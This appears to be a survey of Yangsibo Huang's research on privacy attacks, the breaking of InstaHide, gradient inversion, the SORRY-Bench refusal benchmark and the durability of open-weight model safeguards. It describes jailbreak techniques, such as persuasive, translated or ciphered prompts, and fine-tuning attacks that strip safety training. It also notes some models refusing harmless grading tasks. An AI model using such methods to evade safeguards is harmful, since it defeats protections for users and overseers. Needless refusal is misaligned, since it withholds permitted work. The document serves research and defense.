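# Yangsibo Huang: from privacy research at Princeton to Google

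## Education, and the InstaHide method for training on private images

Yangsibo Huang is a machine learning researcher who studies how models leak or retain the data they learn from, and how their safety measures fail. Huang's web page lists a current position as a research scientist at Google in New York, following a doctorate at Princeton University. Huang's main work in the first years at Princeton was InstaHide, a method for scrambling private images so that an outsider could train a model on them without seeing the originals. InstaHide won a prize in December 2020, a month after other researchers broke it.

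The dates here come from Huang's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to December 2023. Huang studied at Zhejiang University in China from 2015 to 2019 and earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and entrepreneurship management. From September 2018 to April 2019, Huang was a visiting researcher at Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital, working on machine learning for clinical data. Huang also co-wrote two early medical papers, one on outlining the pancreas in CT scans (second of five authors, with equal credit to the first) and one on calculating radiotherapy doses (third of five). Huang began a doctoral program in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton in 2019, and interned at Meta in 2022 and at Google from late 2022 through 2023 before taking a post at Google. Neither the CV nor the web page gives a date for the doctorate or the start of that post.

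Huang's page and CV name two advisers, Kai Li, who builds distributed and parallel computing systems, and Sanjeev Arora, who works on machine learning theory. Accounts of this period sometimes name Li as Huang's only adviser, and Schultz (2020), in *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*, mentions no other.

All the later work uses the following terms. A network learns from its training data in batches, and for each batch the computer calculates a gradient, the list of adjustments to the model's weights. One pass through all the data is an epoch. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. Either kind of training can lead to memorization, where a model retains specific training examples and can reproduce or recognize them. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data and sends only gradients to a central server.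 Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, and engineers usually meet it by adding noise.

### How InstaHide encodes an image

The project goes back to a campus visit in the spring of 2019, when Huang was still deciding whether to come to Princeton. According to Schultz, Li asked about Huang's interest in using machine learning for clinical decisions, and said that hospitals want to learn from each other's data but must keep patients' records private. Huang later met Zhao Song, a postdoctoral theorist, in a hallway of the computer science building. Their first idea was interesting, but Huang thought it was unlikely to have much impact, and Li and Song suggested bringing in Arora. The four then wrote InstaHide, with Huang as first author.

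The existing tools all had a price. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data slow training by orders of magnitude. Differentially private training lost about 20 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Federated learning was cheap, but by 2020 it was known that an eavesdropper could reconstruct images from gradients. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a light scrambling step that a participant could add to an ordinary training pipeline:

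1. Take a private image x and pick k − 1 other images s₂, …, sₖ at random. In the stronger version, one of these is private and the rest come from a large public collection such as ImageNet.
2. Draw k random nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λₖ that sum to 1, with none above 0.65, and add the images together pixel by pixel in those proportions.
3. Flip the sign of each pixel, or leave it alone, on the toss of a coin. (Pixel values here run from negative to positive.)
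4. Mix the labels of the private images with the same weights, and train on the result.

The encoded image is x̃ = σ∘(λ₁x + Σλᵢsᵢ), where σ is the random pattern of +1s and −1s and ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The participant makes all the random choices again for every image in every epoch, so fifty epochs of training produce fifty different encodings of each private image.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 in the private image and −0.2 in a single other image, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.22. After the coin toss, an observer sees either 0.22 or −0.22. Because the toss is independent of the image, the observed sign carries no information, and the observer can drop it and keep 0.22. The flip hides only whether the mixture was originally positive or negative, which is exactly what taking the absolute value would hide. Huang and colleagues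 note this equivalence in a footnote. However, a picture with randomly flipped signs looks like static, while the absolute value of the same picture often still looks like the picture.

Accuracy was good. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network reached 94.8 percent, while networks trained on encodings reached 90 to 91 percent with k = 4 and a little under 90 percent with k = 6. Training took less than 5 percent longer. On full-size ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 77.4 to 72.6 percent when the user also encoded the test images, and to 1.4 percent on plain test images.

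The argument for InstaHide's security was a conjecture about how much computation an attack would take. A brute-force attacker must guess which k − 2 public images went into the mixture, which takes about N^(k−2) tries for a collection of N images. With N around ten million, that is 10¹⁴ tries for k = 4 and 10²⁸ for k = 6. In support, Huang and colleagues cited the problem of finding which k vectors from a public list add up to a given total. This problem is known to be hard for the worst possible vectors, but they acknowledged that photographs are not the worst case.

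Their own analysis of the mixing step alone (a technique known as Mixup) gave good reason to be wary of such estimates. An attacker can avoid a brute-force search, which looks hopeless there too, by multiplying each public image with the mixture, pixel by pixel, and summing the products. Images that are in the mixture give a clearly higher total, so the attacker needs only one pass through the collection. The sign mask was supposed to block this attack, so InstaHide's security depended heavily on a step equivalent to taking absolute values.

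The team invited attacks by releasing a public challenge of 5,000 encoded images, made by encoding each of 100 private images 50 times at k = 6. They also extended the approach to language in TextHide, a 2020 paper with Huang as the first of five authors. In December 2020, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. According to Schultz, the competition drew 208 proposals from 26 countries, and second place came with $50,000.

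### The break, and the argument over it

By then, Carlini, Deng and colleagues had broken the challenge, as they described in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). They first took the absolute value of every encoding, which removes the mask. They then trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings share a private image, and it was right 91 percent of the time on held-out pairs. Scoring all pairs of the 5,000 encodings took ten minutes, and they used the scores to sort the encodings into 100 groups, one per private image. A second network, which compared each encoding with four members of a group at once, raised the accuracy to 96 percent. They could read the mixing weights almost directly from the mixed labels. This left a large system of equations in which the private images are the unknowns and the public images act as noise that averages out. Solving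 it gave recognizable, nearly identical copies of all 100 images.

Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, reported that the attack took about 12 hours on a single P100 graphics processor, or less than $20 of rented time. Most of that time went to training the comparison network, which an attacker can reuse; a fresh set of 100 CIFAR-10 images then took two GPU hours and two CPU hours. A separate attack cost about $4. The InstaHide code drew its sign flips from an ordinary pseudorandom number generator, whose state an attacker can work out, and this let the team undo the flips exactly. This was a bug in the code and not a fault of the scheme, though it could not have arisen if the code had taken absolute values instead.

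Carlini and colleagues also proved that no encoding of this general kind can both be useful for training and make encodings of different data cryptographically indistinguishable. The theorems do not rule out some other encoding that resists full reconstruction. The evidence against InstaHide itself is the images recovered from its encodings.

Carlini objected to the prize for reasons beyond the break. He wrote that the InstaHide paper made no refutable privacy claim, because it called the method private without defining what an attacker should be unable to learn. He also objected that its hardness result concerned artificial worst cases and showed nothing about photographs. He explicitly exempted Huang from his criticism, calling her an "early-career PhD student who executed on this idea with care and precision", and he praised the code and the experiments. He first wrote that the team did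 not withdraw its entry after the break, but on 7 December he added a correction saying the authors had told him that they disclosed the attack to the prize committee, which made the award with full knowledge of it.

Carlini is largely right about definitions, but "no refutable claim" overstates it a little. Huang and colleagues conjectured, based on overlapping histograms and a statistical test, that an attacker would find it hard to tell which encodings came from the same image. The comparison network refuted that conjecture.

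The InstaHide team had replied in mid-November that variants of the method would escape the attack. In one, a model would train first on public images and then be fine-tuned on encodings for only ten epochs, so that far fewer encodings of each image would exist. In another, a user would encode images only when querying a finished model, and would release one encoding of each. The team also said that in federated learning the attacker sees gradients computed from encodings, not the encodings themselves, and that they had never intended InstaHide to match RSA, the standard public-key encryption system.

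Carlini and colleagues went on to test the point about variants. They built a second attack that needs only one encoding per image. A generative network estimates the missing signs, and the attacker then finds the public images that best match the mixture and subtracts them. At k = 4, this identified all three public images in 69 percent of cases, which shows that a single encoding is not inherently safe. The attacker needs the public collection, though, and the one in the test held only 9,900 pictures, so a single encoding mixed with images from all of ImageNet might be harder to break. Raising k does not help, because a sum of more public images looks more like plain noise, and the first attack works well despite noise.

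Nobody had claimed that InstaHide was as strong as RSA. Disclaiming that level of security does not establish what level InstaHide does offer, and modest aims cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 10²⁸ tries and $20. Carlini added that the disclaimer had appeared only after the break. The revised InstaHide paper contains it, but the same revision discusses the attack, so it cannot show whether the disclaimer came first. In late December, Song still held a version of this view, telling Schultz that the right question about a system is how quickly someone can break it.

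The reply about federated learning has more substance, since the attack did need the encodings. But it was also a retreat from the original security argument, which assumed an attacker who held every encoding and concluded that even this attacker would fail. The paper had also suggested that clients with little computing power might send their encodings straight to the server. Still, it was fair to ask how well InstaHide protects images when only gradients are visible. The InstaHide paper had tested one such attack, published in 2019, on CIFAR-10 images, and the attack failed, but a substantially stronger one appeared in 2020.

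### Recovering images from gradients

Huang took that question up the next year. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, examined attacks that reconstruct training images from a gradient. Huang is first of five authors, and the NeurIPS conference chose the paper for an oral presentation. (Two neighboring lines of work, an audit of data removal in 2021 and attacks on private text with the Princeton language researcher Danqi Chen, belong to later parts of the story.)

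The attacker starts from a random image, computes the gradient that this image would produce, and adjusts the pixels until that gradient points the same way as the intercepted one. An added term favors smooth, photograph-like results. Huang and colleagues examined the code of the strongest attack then available, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues had published in 2020, and found that it assumed the attacker had two things that a real eavesdropper might not have.

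The attack assumed that the attacker already knew the batch normalization statistics and the labels of the private images. Many networks rescale the inputs to each layer by the mean and variance of the current batch, but a client in federated learning doesn't need to send those private numbers. An attacker can calculate the label of a single image from the gradient. But when several images in a batch belong to the same class, as often happens with ten classes, the attacker can't tell from this calculation how many there are or which ones they are.

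Without the exact statistics, the team's best attack still recovered a batch of 16 small CIFAR-10 images, with some detail lost, but its reconstruction of a single full-size ImageNet photograph was unrecognizable. Withholding the labels also degraded the CIFAR-10 recoveries. These results give anyone running a federated system a reason not to share the statistics.

To test defenses, the team gave the attacker both pieces of information back. Against InstaHide, they also let the attacker know which private images were in each mixture and in what proportions. They used the weaker version of InstaHide, which mixes in no public images. They also tested Mixup, which is InstaHide's mixing step without the sign flips, and gradient pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. The table gives results for batches of 32 images. The mismatch score measures how different a recovered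 image looks from the original, so a higher score means more privacy.

| Defense | Test accuracy (%) | Average mismatch | Mismatch of the best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Pruning, 90% of entries | 90.6 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pruning, 99.9% of entries | 83.6 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mixup, k = 4 | 92.3 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| InstaHide, k = 4 | 90.0 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| InstaHide, k = 4, with 90% pruning | 86.1 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

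InstaHide alone beat even the heaviest pruning on this score and reduced accuracy less, but the outlines of private images remained faintly visible, and the team concluded that it was not enough by itself. Combining it with 90 percent pruning made the recovered images almost unrecognizable and lowered accuracy by about seven points. The 2020 reply about federated learning was therefore half right, since working from gradients does make the attacker's job harder, but even then InstaHide has to be combined with another defense.

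Huang and colleagues also estimated how much computing time a full recovery would take. Without a defense, or with pruning alone, an attacker needs a quarter of a GPU hour to attack an image. With InstaHide, the attacker must first recover encodings from many gradients and then run the 2020 attack on all of them. Together these steps take about 934 GPU hours if the client holds 5,000 images, and 4.2 million if it holds 500,000. Nearly all of the larger figure comes from comparing every encoding with every other. That estimate applies to one known method, and the InstaHide episode had just shown how much a better method can reduce the computing time.

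According to the paper's abstract, the best attacks "can currently be defended against with minor data utility loss". A different kind of attack later put part of that conclusion in doubt. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to turn gradients back into images, instead of reconstructing them by trial and correction. The attacker collects images similar to the private ones, runs them through the shared model, applies the same defense the clients use, and trains the network on the resulting pairs of gradient and image. The network can therefore learn to counter a defense that the attacker knows. On CIFAR-10, this attack far outperformed earlier ones when the defense was added noise, 99 percent pruning, or keeping only the sign of each gradient entry. Each training run took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

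That undercuts the table's pruning results, which were measured against an attacker who did not adapt to the defense. It bears less directly on the combined defense, because Wu and colleagues did not test InstaHide, and their image tests used gradients from one or four images, well below the 32 at which the combination did best. They also assumed that the attacker has a good supply of similar images, which are easy to get for CIFAR-10 but may be much harder to get for a particular hospital's scans.

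Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave that assumption a lot of weight in a later review of the field, *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. They sorted the attacks into families and compared them experimentally. The trial-and-correction family needs only the gradient, which makes it the most practical, but its results are poor under ordinary training conditions. In their view, attacks that rely on a trained generator or an auxiliary set of images have too many dependencies to pose much of a threat. A malicious server that tampers with the model can extract good images, but clients can detect the tampering. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a bound on the trial-and-correction attack's error grows with the square root of both batch size and image resolution.

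They advise people building federated systems to use more complicated networks without sigmoid activations, train on larger batches with several local steps before each update, and have clients check the model they receive for tampering. Their advice does not include encoding the images. The recommendation to use larger batches agrees with that of Huang and colleagues, who warned in 2021 that batches of fewer than 32 images were unsafe.

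## The move to language models: privacy leaks and tests of safeguards

The trial-and-correction attacks on images work poorly on text because an attacker can't adjust a word slightly. By early 2022, an eavesdropper could recover text only from batches of a few sentences. Huang's next two privacy papers, both written with Kai Li and Danqi Chen, studied the problem in language models. By late 2023, Huang was asking a similar question about safeguards, the measures meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or leave it unable to help with them.

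### Private text in gradients and datastores

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) shows that text can be recovered from batches of up to 128 sentences. Huang is second of six authors and shares first-author credit with Samyak Gupta.

The attacker in this study watches the traffic between one participant and the server, and so has both the gradient and the current model. A language model keeps a row of numbers for every word in its vocabulary, and a batch of text produces nonzero gradients only in the rows for the words it contains. The attacker can therefore tell which words are in the batch, but not their order. The attacker then uses the model to build sentences from those words, one word at a time, keeping the most probable partial sentences at each step. Finally, the attacker shuffles phrases and words in search of an order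 that scores better. In the team's example, this last stage turns "The mouse chases the cat" into "The cat chases the mouse".

They tested the attack on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, using Wikipedia articles and emails from the energy company Enron. When a batch held only one sentence, the attack recovered it almost word for word. With larger batches, it recovered parts of sentences and filled the gaps with plausible invented text. For a Wikipedia sentence about a film directed by Max von Sydow, the recovered version kept the director but added a mention of Warner Bros. After 100 rounds on batches of 16, the attack had recovered about a third of the sentences by a lenient standard of overlap, and only 7 percent of its guesses met that standard. An eavesdropper could learn names and topics this way but couldn't trust the details.

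Pruning had given images some protection but was nearly useless for text. With 99.99 percent of the gradient entries set to zero, the attacker still found 90 percent of the words, while the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 11.5 to 19.2. Differentially private training hid the words at its strictest setting, with a perplexity of 16.3.

Gupta and colleagues proposed a simpler defense: keeping the word table fixed during training so that participants send no gradient for it. This hid the word list completely. Perplexity on Wikipedia barely rose for a model that had already learned from public text, from 11.40 to 11.48, but it rose from 27 to 119 for a model trained from scratch. The other layers still send gradients, so the defense doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that use those. Attacks have also improved since. *Stealing Exact Training Data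 from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes one in which a participant recovers other participants' exact sentences from their combined updates with 100 percent precision, meaning that every sentence the attack returns is genuine, though it may miss many.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, studied models that look things up as they write. Huang is first of five authors. Each entry in such a model's datastore pairs a numerical summary of some text with the word that came next. To predict a word y after a text x, the model finds the k most similar entries, checks which words followed them, and blends the result with its ordinary prediction:

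p(y|x) = λ·p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(y|x)

λ is the weight given to the datastore. The team imagined a company, such as a bank, that offers the public a model built on private text, and a malicious user who can query the model but cannot see inside it. The private text was again Enron emails, and the attacker tried to extract either personal identifiers (phone numbers, email addresses and web links) or whole emails.

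| Model | Perplexity | Identifiers extracted | Emails largely reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with email datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned, with email datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that a private datastore leaks more than fine-tuning does. The datastore alone leaked somewhat more identifiers than fine-tuning but slightly fewer whole emails. The clearer result is that combining the two leaked the most of both.

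The remedy for identifiers was to replace them with random public ones, both in the datastore and in the text used for fine-tuning. Leakage fell to zero, and perplexity rose only slightly, from 16.12 to 16.38. Results were slightly better with two versions of the model, one trained on cleaned text, which processed the user's prompt, and one trained on the original text, which indexed the datastore.

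This works only when software can spot the sensitive part. No rule can find everything private in an email, and the team found no good solution for whole emails. Their most protective combination that still used private data had a public datastore and a public model to process prompts. It cut reconstructions from 656 to 54, but its perplexity of 31.57 was worse than that of the public model alone, which leaks nothing. Huang and colleagues described these methods as preliminary and cautioned that other retrieval designs might behave differently.

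### SORRY-Bench and the measurement of refusal

Much of the safety work concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2024), with Huang as first of five authors, concluded that developers were releasing such models after seriously inadequate safety training and testing. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), with Huang third of nine and sharing first-author credit, concluded that small changes to the weights could undo these models' safety training. Chen was the last author of the 2023 retrieval paper and the jailbreak paper. Peter Henderson, a Princeton researcher who works on AI, law and policy, was the last author of the brittleness paper and took part in all the projects in the rest of this section.

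Researchers need a way to count refusals to tell whether a safeguard has failed. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for this, named after the usual opening of a refusal. Huang is fourth of its 16 authors and one of four lead authors. The other authors include Li, Chen and Henderson.

Earlier tests covered some topics much more than others. Across ten existing datasets, the team found about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm, so a model could score well overall while handling self-harm badly. The team merged the datasets' categories and split vague ones such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones such as fraud and crimes involving animals. GPT-4 then sorted the existing prompts into the new categories. Four authors examined the prompts that didn't fit and revised the list until they agreed that it needed no more changes. The final list had 44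 categories in four groups: hate speech, help with crimes or civil wrongs, potentially inappropriate topics, and advice that a model may not be qualified to give.

Each category has ten prompts, for a total of 440, all written as direct instructions. The team rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, which added 8,800 prompts. Six of the rewrites change the style, such as by using slang or misspellings, five add persuasion, four put the request into a code or cipher, and five translate it. Because every set of rewrites uses the same 440 requests, a change in a model's refusal rate can be attributed to the wording.

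A reply counts as fulfillment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Anything else counts as refusal. Six authors labeled 7,040 replies by this rule, half to the original prompts and half to rewritten ones. They used 2,640 labels to train automatic graders and the other 4,400 to test them.

About 70 percent of the labeled replies were refusals, so a grader that called everything a refusal would be right 70 percent of the time. The team therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

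κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The lazy grader scores zero on this measure, and GPT-4o scored 0.79. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.54 before fine-tuning on the human labels and 0.81 after. It graded all 440 replies in about 11 seconds, while GPT-4o took more than four minutes. Searching for stock refusal phrases scored only 0.37. Some safety-trained models did very badly as graders because they refused to grade when the request was unsafe.

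The team adopted the fine-tuned Mistral. If it labels replies as fulfilling the request about as often as people do, a kappa of 0.81 means its labels match theirs on roughly 92 percent of replies. That is good, but an error rate near 8 percent matters when two models' scores differ by only a few points. The training and test labels also covered the same 440 prompts, so the kappa doesn't measure how well the grader would do on unfamiliar requests.

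Xie and colleagues compared 56 models, though the scores are now dated. GPT-4o fulfilled 30 percent of the unsafe requests, Claude 2 less than 10 percent, and one Mistral model 67 percent. Newer models were not always stricter. The rate for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model rose from 12 percent in Llama 2 to 35 percent in Llama 3, while Google's fell from 33 percent in Gemini Pro to 7 percent in Gemini 1.5.

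Some of these differences reflect company policy more than safeguard failures. Nearly every model gave legal advice, but one Gemini model always refused. GPT-4o mostly answered questions about adult topics but refused to write explicit material, which matched the rules OpenAI had published in May 2024. A single overall score doesn't show this distinction, and SORRY-Bench's maintainers tell users on the dataset's page, *sorry bench 202503*, to leave out categories they consider permissible.

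Refusal varied with how the prompts were rewritten. Persuasive wording raised fulfillment in almost every case, sometimes by more than 60 points. Translation into Tamil, Marathi or Malayalam raised it by 20 points or more for several newer models and lowered it for older ones with little ability in those languages. Mistral's rate fell from 67 percent to about zero when the requests were in cipher, because its replies were nonsense, which counts as refusal. A low score can therefore mean either that a model refuses unsafe requests or that it can't process the prompt.

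Researchers still use SORRY-Bench in 2026, mostly as one test among several. The Stanford AIMS Lab's catalog entry, *SORRY-Bench*, lists it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses it as one of four supplementary checks on a method for reducing needless refusals. *PsychoSafe* (2026) pairs it with a test of harmless requests, as the SORRY-Bench paper recommends, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on SORRY-Bench. Since the benchmark is public, its prompts also end up in training data. The PsychoSafe training set contained 37 of the 440 prompts, which the researchers had to remove before testing.

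Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses an edition with 450 prompts in 45 categories. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) replaces the fine-tuned grader with GPT-4o mini and a written version of the rules. The choice of grader can greatly affect results. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a wider audit of refusal tests, two graders agreed almost perfectly on refusals of harmless requests (correlation 0.99) but only weakly on harmful compliance in borderline replies (0.36).

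### When a safeguard counts as durable

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or close their accounts. Any protection has to be in the weights, and an attacker can change those by fine-tuning. In 2024 two research teams announced safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran both teams' tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Huang, the fourth of ten authors, is listed under both Princeton and Google and did part of the work as a doctoral student. Nicholas Carlini, who had led the attack on InstaHide, is the third author.

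One of the safeguards, RepNoise, scrambles how a model internally processes harmful questions. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90 percent of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other, TAR, suppresses knowledge relevant to weapons and then trains the model to resist recovering it. Tamirisa et al. (2025) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and Qi and colleagues cite a claim of up to 5,000.

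The original RepNoise test presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the order and ran the test five times. In two of the three settings, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR's published results fell within the range of five repeated runs, but the worst run for each attack raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology above 60 percent, close to the original model's level and well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

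Nothing in the original reports was false, but a single run is a poor test of security. If an attack works one time in five, a researcher who tries it once will usually see the defense hold, but an attacker who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Other details of the tests mattered too. Attacks were more reliable with standard training software than with the defenders' own code, and small changes to the training settings also made them more reliable. An early version of TAR scored near chance when graded on the answer letter it ranked highest, but above 45 percent when the questions were in its normal chat format and people or GPT-4o graded its full answers. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. In the RepNoise study, three-quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data used for training and attack.

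Averages can also hide failures. TAR's developers tested 28 "adversaries" and reported the mean result, but 20 of them were the same kind of attack on the same dataset with different settings. Two of the 28 used a common form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power, and they largely broke the defense. The developers reported these two failures themselves, but the failures had little effect on the average, even though a real attacker would use the method that works.

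Qi and colleagues ask anyone who claims a safeguard is durable to state exactly which changes to the model it should survive. They compare this with ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Within the stated limits, they say, developers should repeat attacks, use well-tested software, report the worst result, design attacks against the particular defense, and check for side effects. Developers should also be cautious about saying a model has "unlearned" something, since both models regained much of the suppressed ability after training on unrelated material.

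These demands are reasonable, but the third is hard to meet because nobody can try every way of changing a model's weights, which is why Qi and colleagues want narrower claims. Their experiments cover two defenses and don't show that durable safeguards are impossible. The researchers accept that even an imperfect safeguard may make attacks harder or prevent accidental damage by ordinary users.

Newer defenses start earlier, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filters dangerous material out of the data before training. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest advance so far but describes the remaining barriers as "frighteningly low". *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that more recent defenses are still weak. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* says that resistance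 to fine-tuning may be too narrow a goal, because people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal activity without training it.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously test what their models can do once the safeguards are removed.

### Protection for outside testers

At Princeton, Huang also organized a seminar on alignment and safety with Sadhika Malladi, a co-author on later unlearning research. Huang's most direct public position on policy is a proposal to protect people outside AI companies who test the companies' systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed this in March, accompanied by an open letter. Huang is seventh of the paper's 23 authors and Henderson is last.

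They complained that companies' terms of service prohibit much of the testing that finds flaws. A researcher who gets a model to produce forbidden output breaks the rules, even if the aim is to report the problem. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They described one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work. They withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers, and acknowledged that their evidence came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work. It therefore can't show how common suspensions were, or how many people the rules had deterred from doing such research at all.

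They asked companies for two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under its terms of service, the main US computer-hacking statute, or the copyright rules against bypassing technical locks.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The company would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would offer independent review of requests for access, a transparent appeals process and reinstatement after mistakes.

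In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period such as 90 days, and avoid harming users or collecting private data. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic both reserved in their existing policies. A company's promise covers only civil claims, so governments would have to provide protection from prosecution.

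One objection is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block suspicious activity while it is happening, and a researcher and an abuser may be typing the same thing. They suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or that companies offer a proper appeal. They concede that advance approval could bring back the favoritism they object to if companies picked only a few friendly partners. An appeal still leaves the researcher locked out until it is decided.

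OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. They also noted that researchers favored Meta's Llama models partly because they could test a downloaded copy without risking an account suspension. Both safeguards in the durability study were built on Llama models.

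## Training data, copyright and unlearning

Privacy rules such as the EU's GDPR let people withdraw permission to use their data. A hospital that trained a model on a patient's scans may then have to delete the files and remove their influence from the model. Before working on language models, Huang helped design a test of whether a model still retains a given set of images, presented in *EMA* (Huang, Li and Li, 2021).

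EMA relies on membership inference, a test that guesses whether a text or image was in a model's training data. Models are usually more accurate and more confident on examples they trained on. The auditor sees only the model's outputs, and trains a second model on similar images to measure how large this difference normally is and set thresholds for three measures: whether the answer is right, how much probability the model gives the right answer, and how concentrated its probabilities are. An image that passes any threshold counts as memorized. Guesses about single images were only about 70 percent accurate at the time, so EMA applies a statistical test to the whole set and concludes that the model has not memorized it if too many images pass none of the thresholds.

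The team trained a model on 4,000 chest X-rays. EMA recognized all five batches of 800 training scans, and correctly identified as unseen 800 other scans from the same collection and 800 from a collection of children's X-rays. These results held even when 40 percent of the auditor's own images were noisy. An earlier method wrongly classified all five training batches as forgotten. EMA tests whether the model memorized the whole set, so a model that kept only some of a patient's scans could still pass.

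### Detecting training text with Min-K% Prob

By 2023, developers had become reluctant to disclose the data they used to train large language models. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to detect whether a text was in that data using only the probabilities the model assigns to the text. The method doesn't require training a second copy of the model, which an outsider can't afford. Huang is fourth of eight authors.

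The detector, Min-K% Prob, works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. An unfamiliar text is likely to contain a few tokens to which the model gave very low probability, and a text from the training data should contain fewer. The score is the mean log-probability of the least likely k percent of tokens:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over those least likely tokens, and E is the number of them. If two passages have ten tokens each and k = 20, only the two least likely tokens in each passage count. Their log-probabilities are −6 and −8 in the first passage, an average of −7, and −3 and −4 in the second, an average of −3.5. With a threshold of −5, the detector labels the first passage as new and the second as training data.

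To test the detector, the team built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. It has 394 pages from after the start of 2023, which can't be in older models' training data, and 394 from before 2017, which probably are. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, and the best earlier method, which uses the average probability of all the tokens, scored 0.67.

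Shi and colleagues then looked for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They set a threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 first published in 2023. On those 100 books, the detector reached an AUC of 0.88. They then ran the detector on excerpts from 100 other copyrighted books in Books3, a collection that developers had used for training. For nearly 90 percent of these books, it flagged more than half of the excerpts. The team called this strong evidence that GPT-3 had been trained on them.

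Both tests compare old text with new text, so a detector could do well by picking up dates or topics, without learning anything about what the model had seen. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a simple classifier on the words in WikiMIA's pages, without any input from a language model. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of new pages, it caught 94.7 percent of the old ones, while the best published detector caught 43.2 percent. Looking only for dates caught 52.3 percent. On the book test, their word classifier scored 0.914, better than Min-K% Prob. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024), a similar classifier reached 0.99 on WikiMIA, and its most useful words were mostly years.

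*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) gives more direct evidence than the classifier result that Min-K% Prob can respond to a text's date rather than to whether a model trained on it. It compared Wikipedia text from the same period as a model's training data with text from after 2023. The model had trained on neither, but Min-K% Prob still told them apart. The date problem also weakens the finding about GPT-3, because the suspect books were all older than the 2023 books that helped set the threshold. Weijia Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer, who co-wrote the Min-K% Prob paper, also co-wrote *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), one of the first papers to raise the problem.

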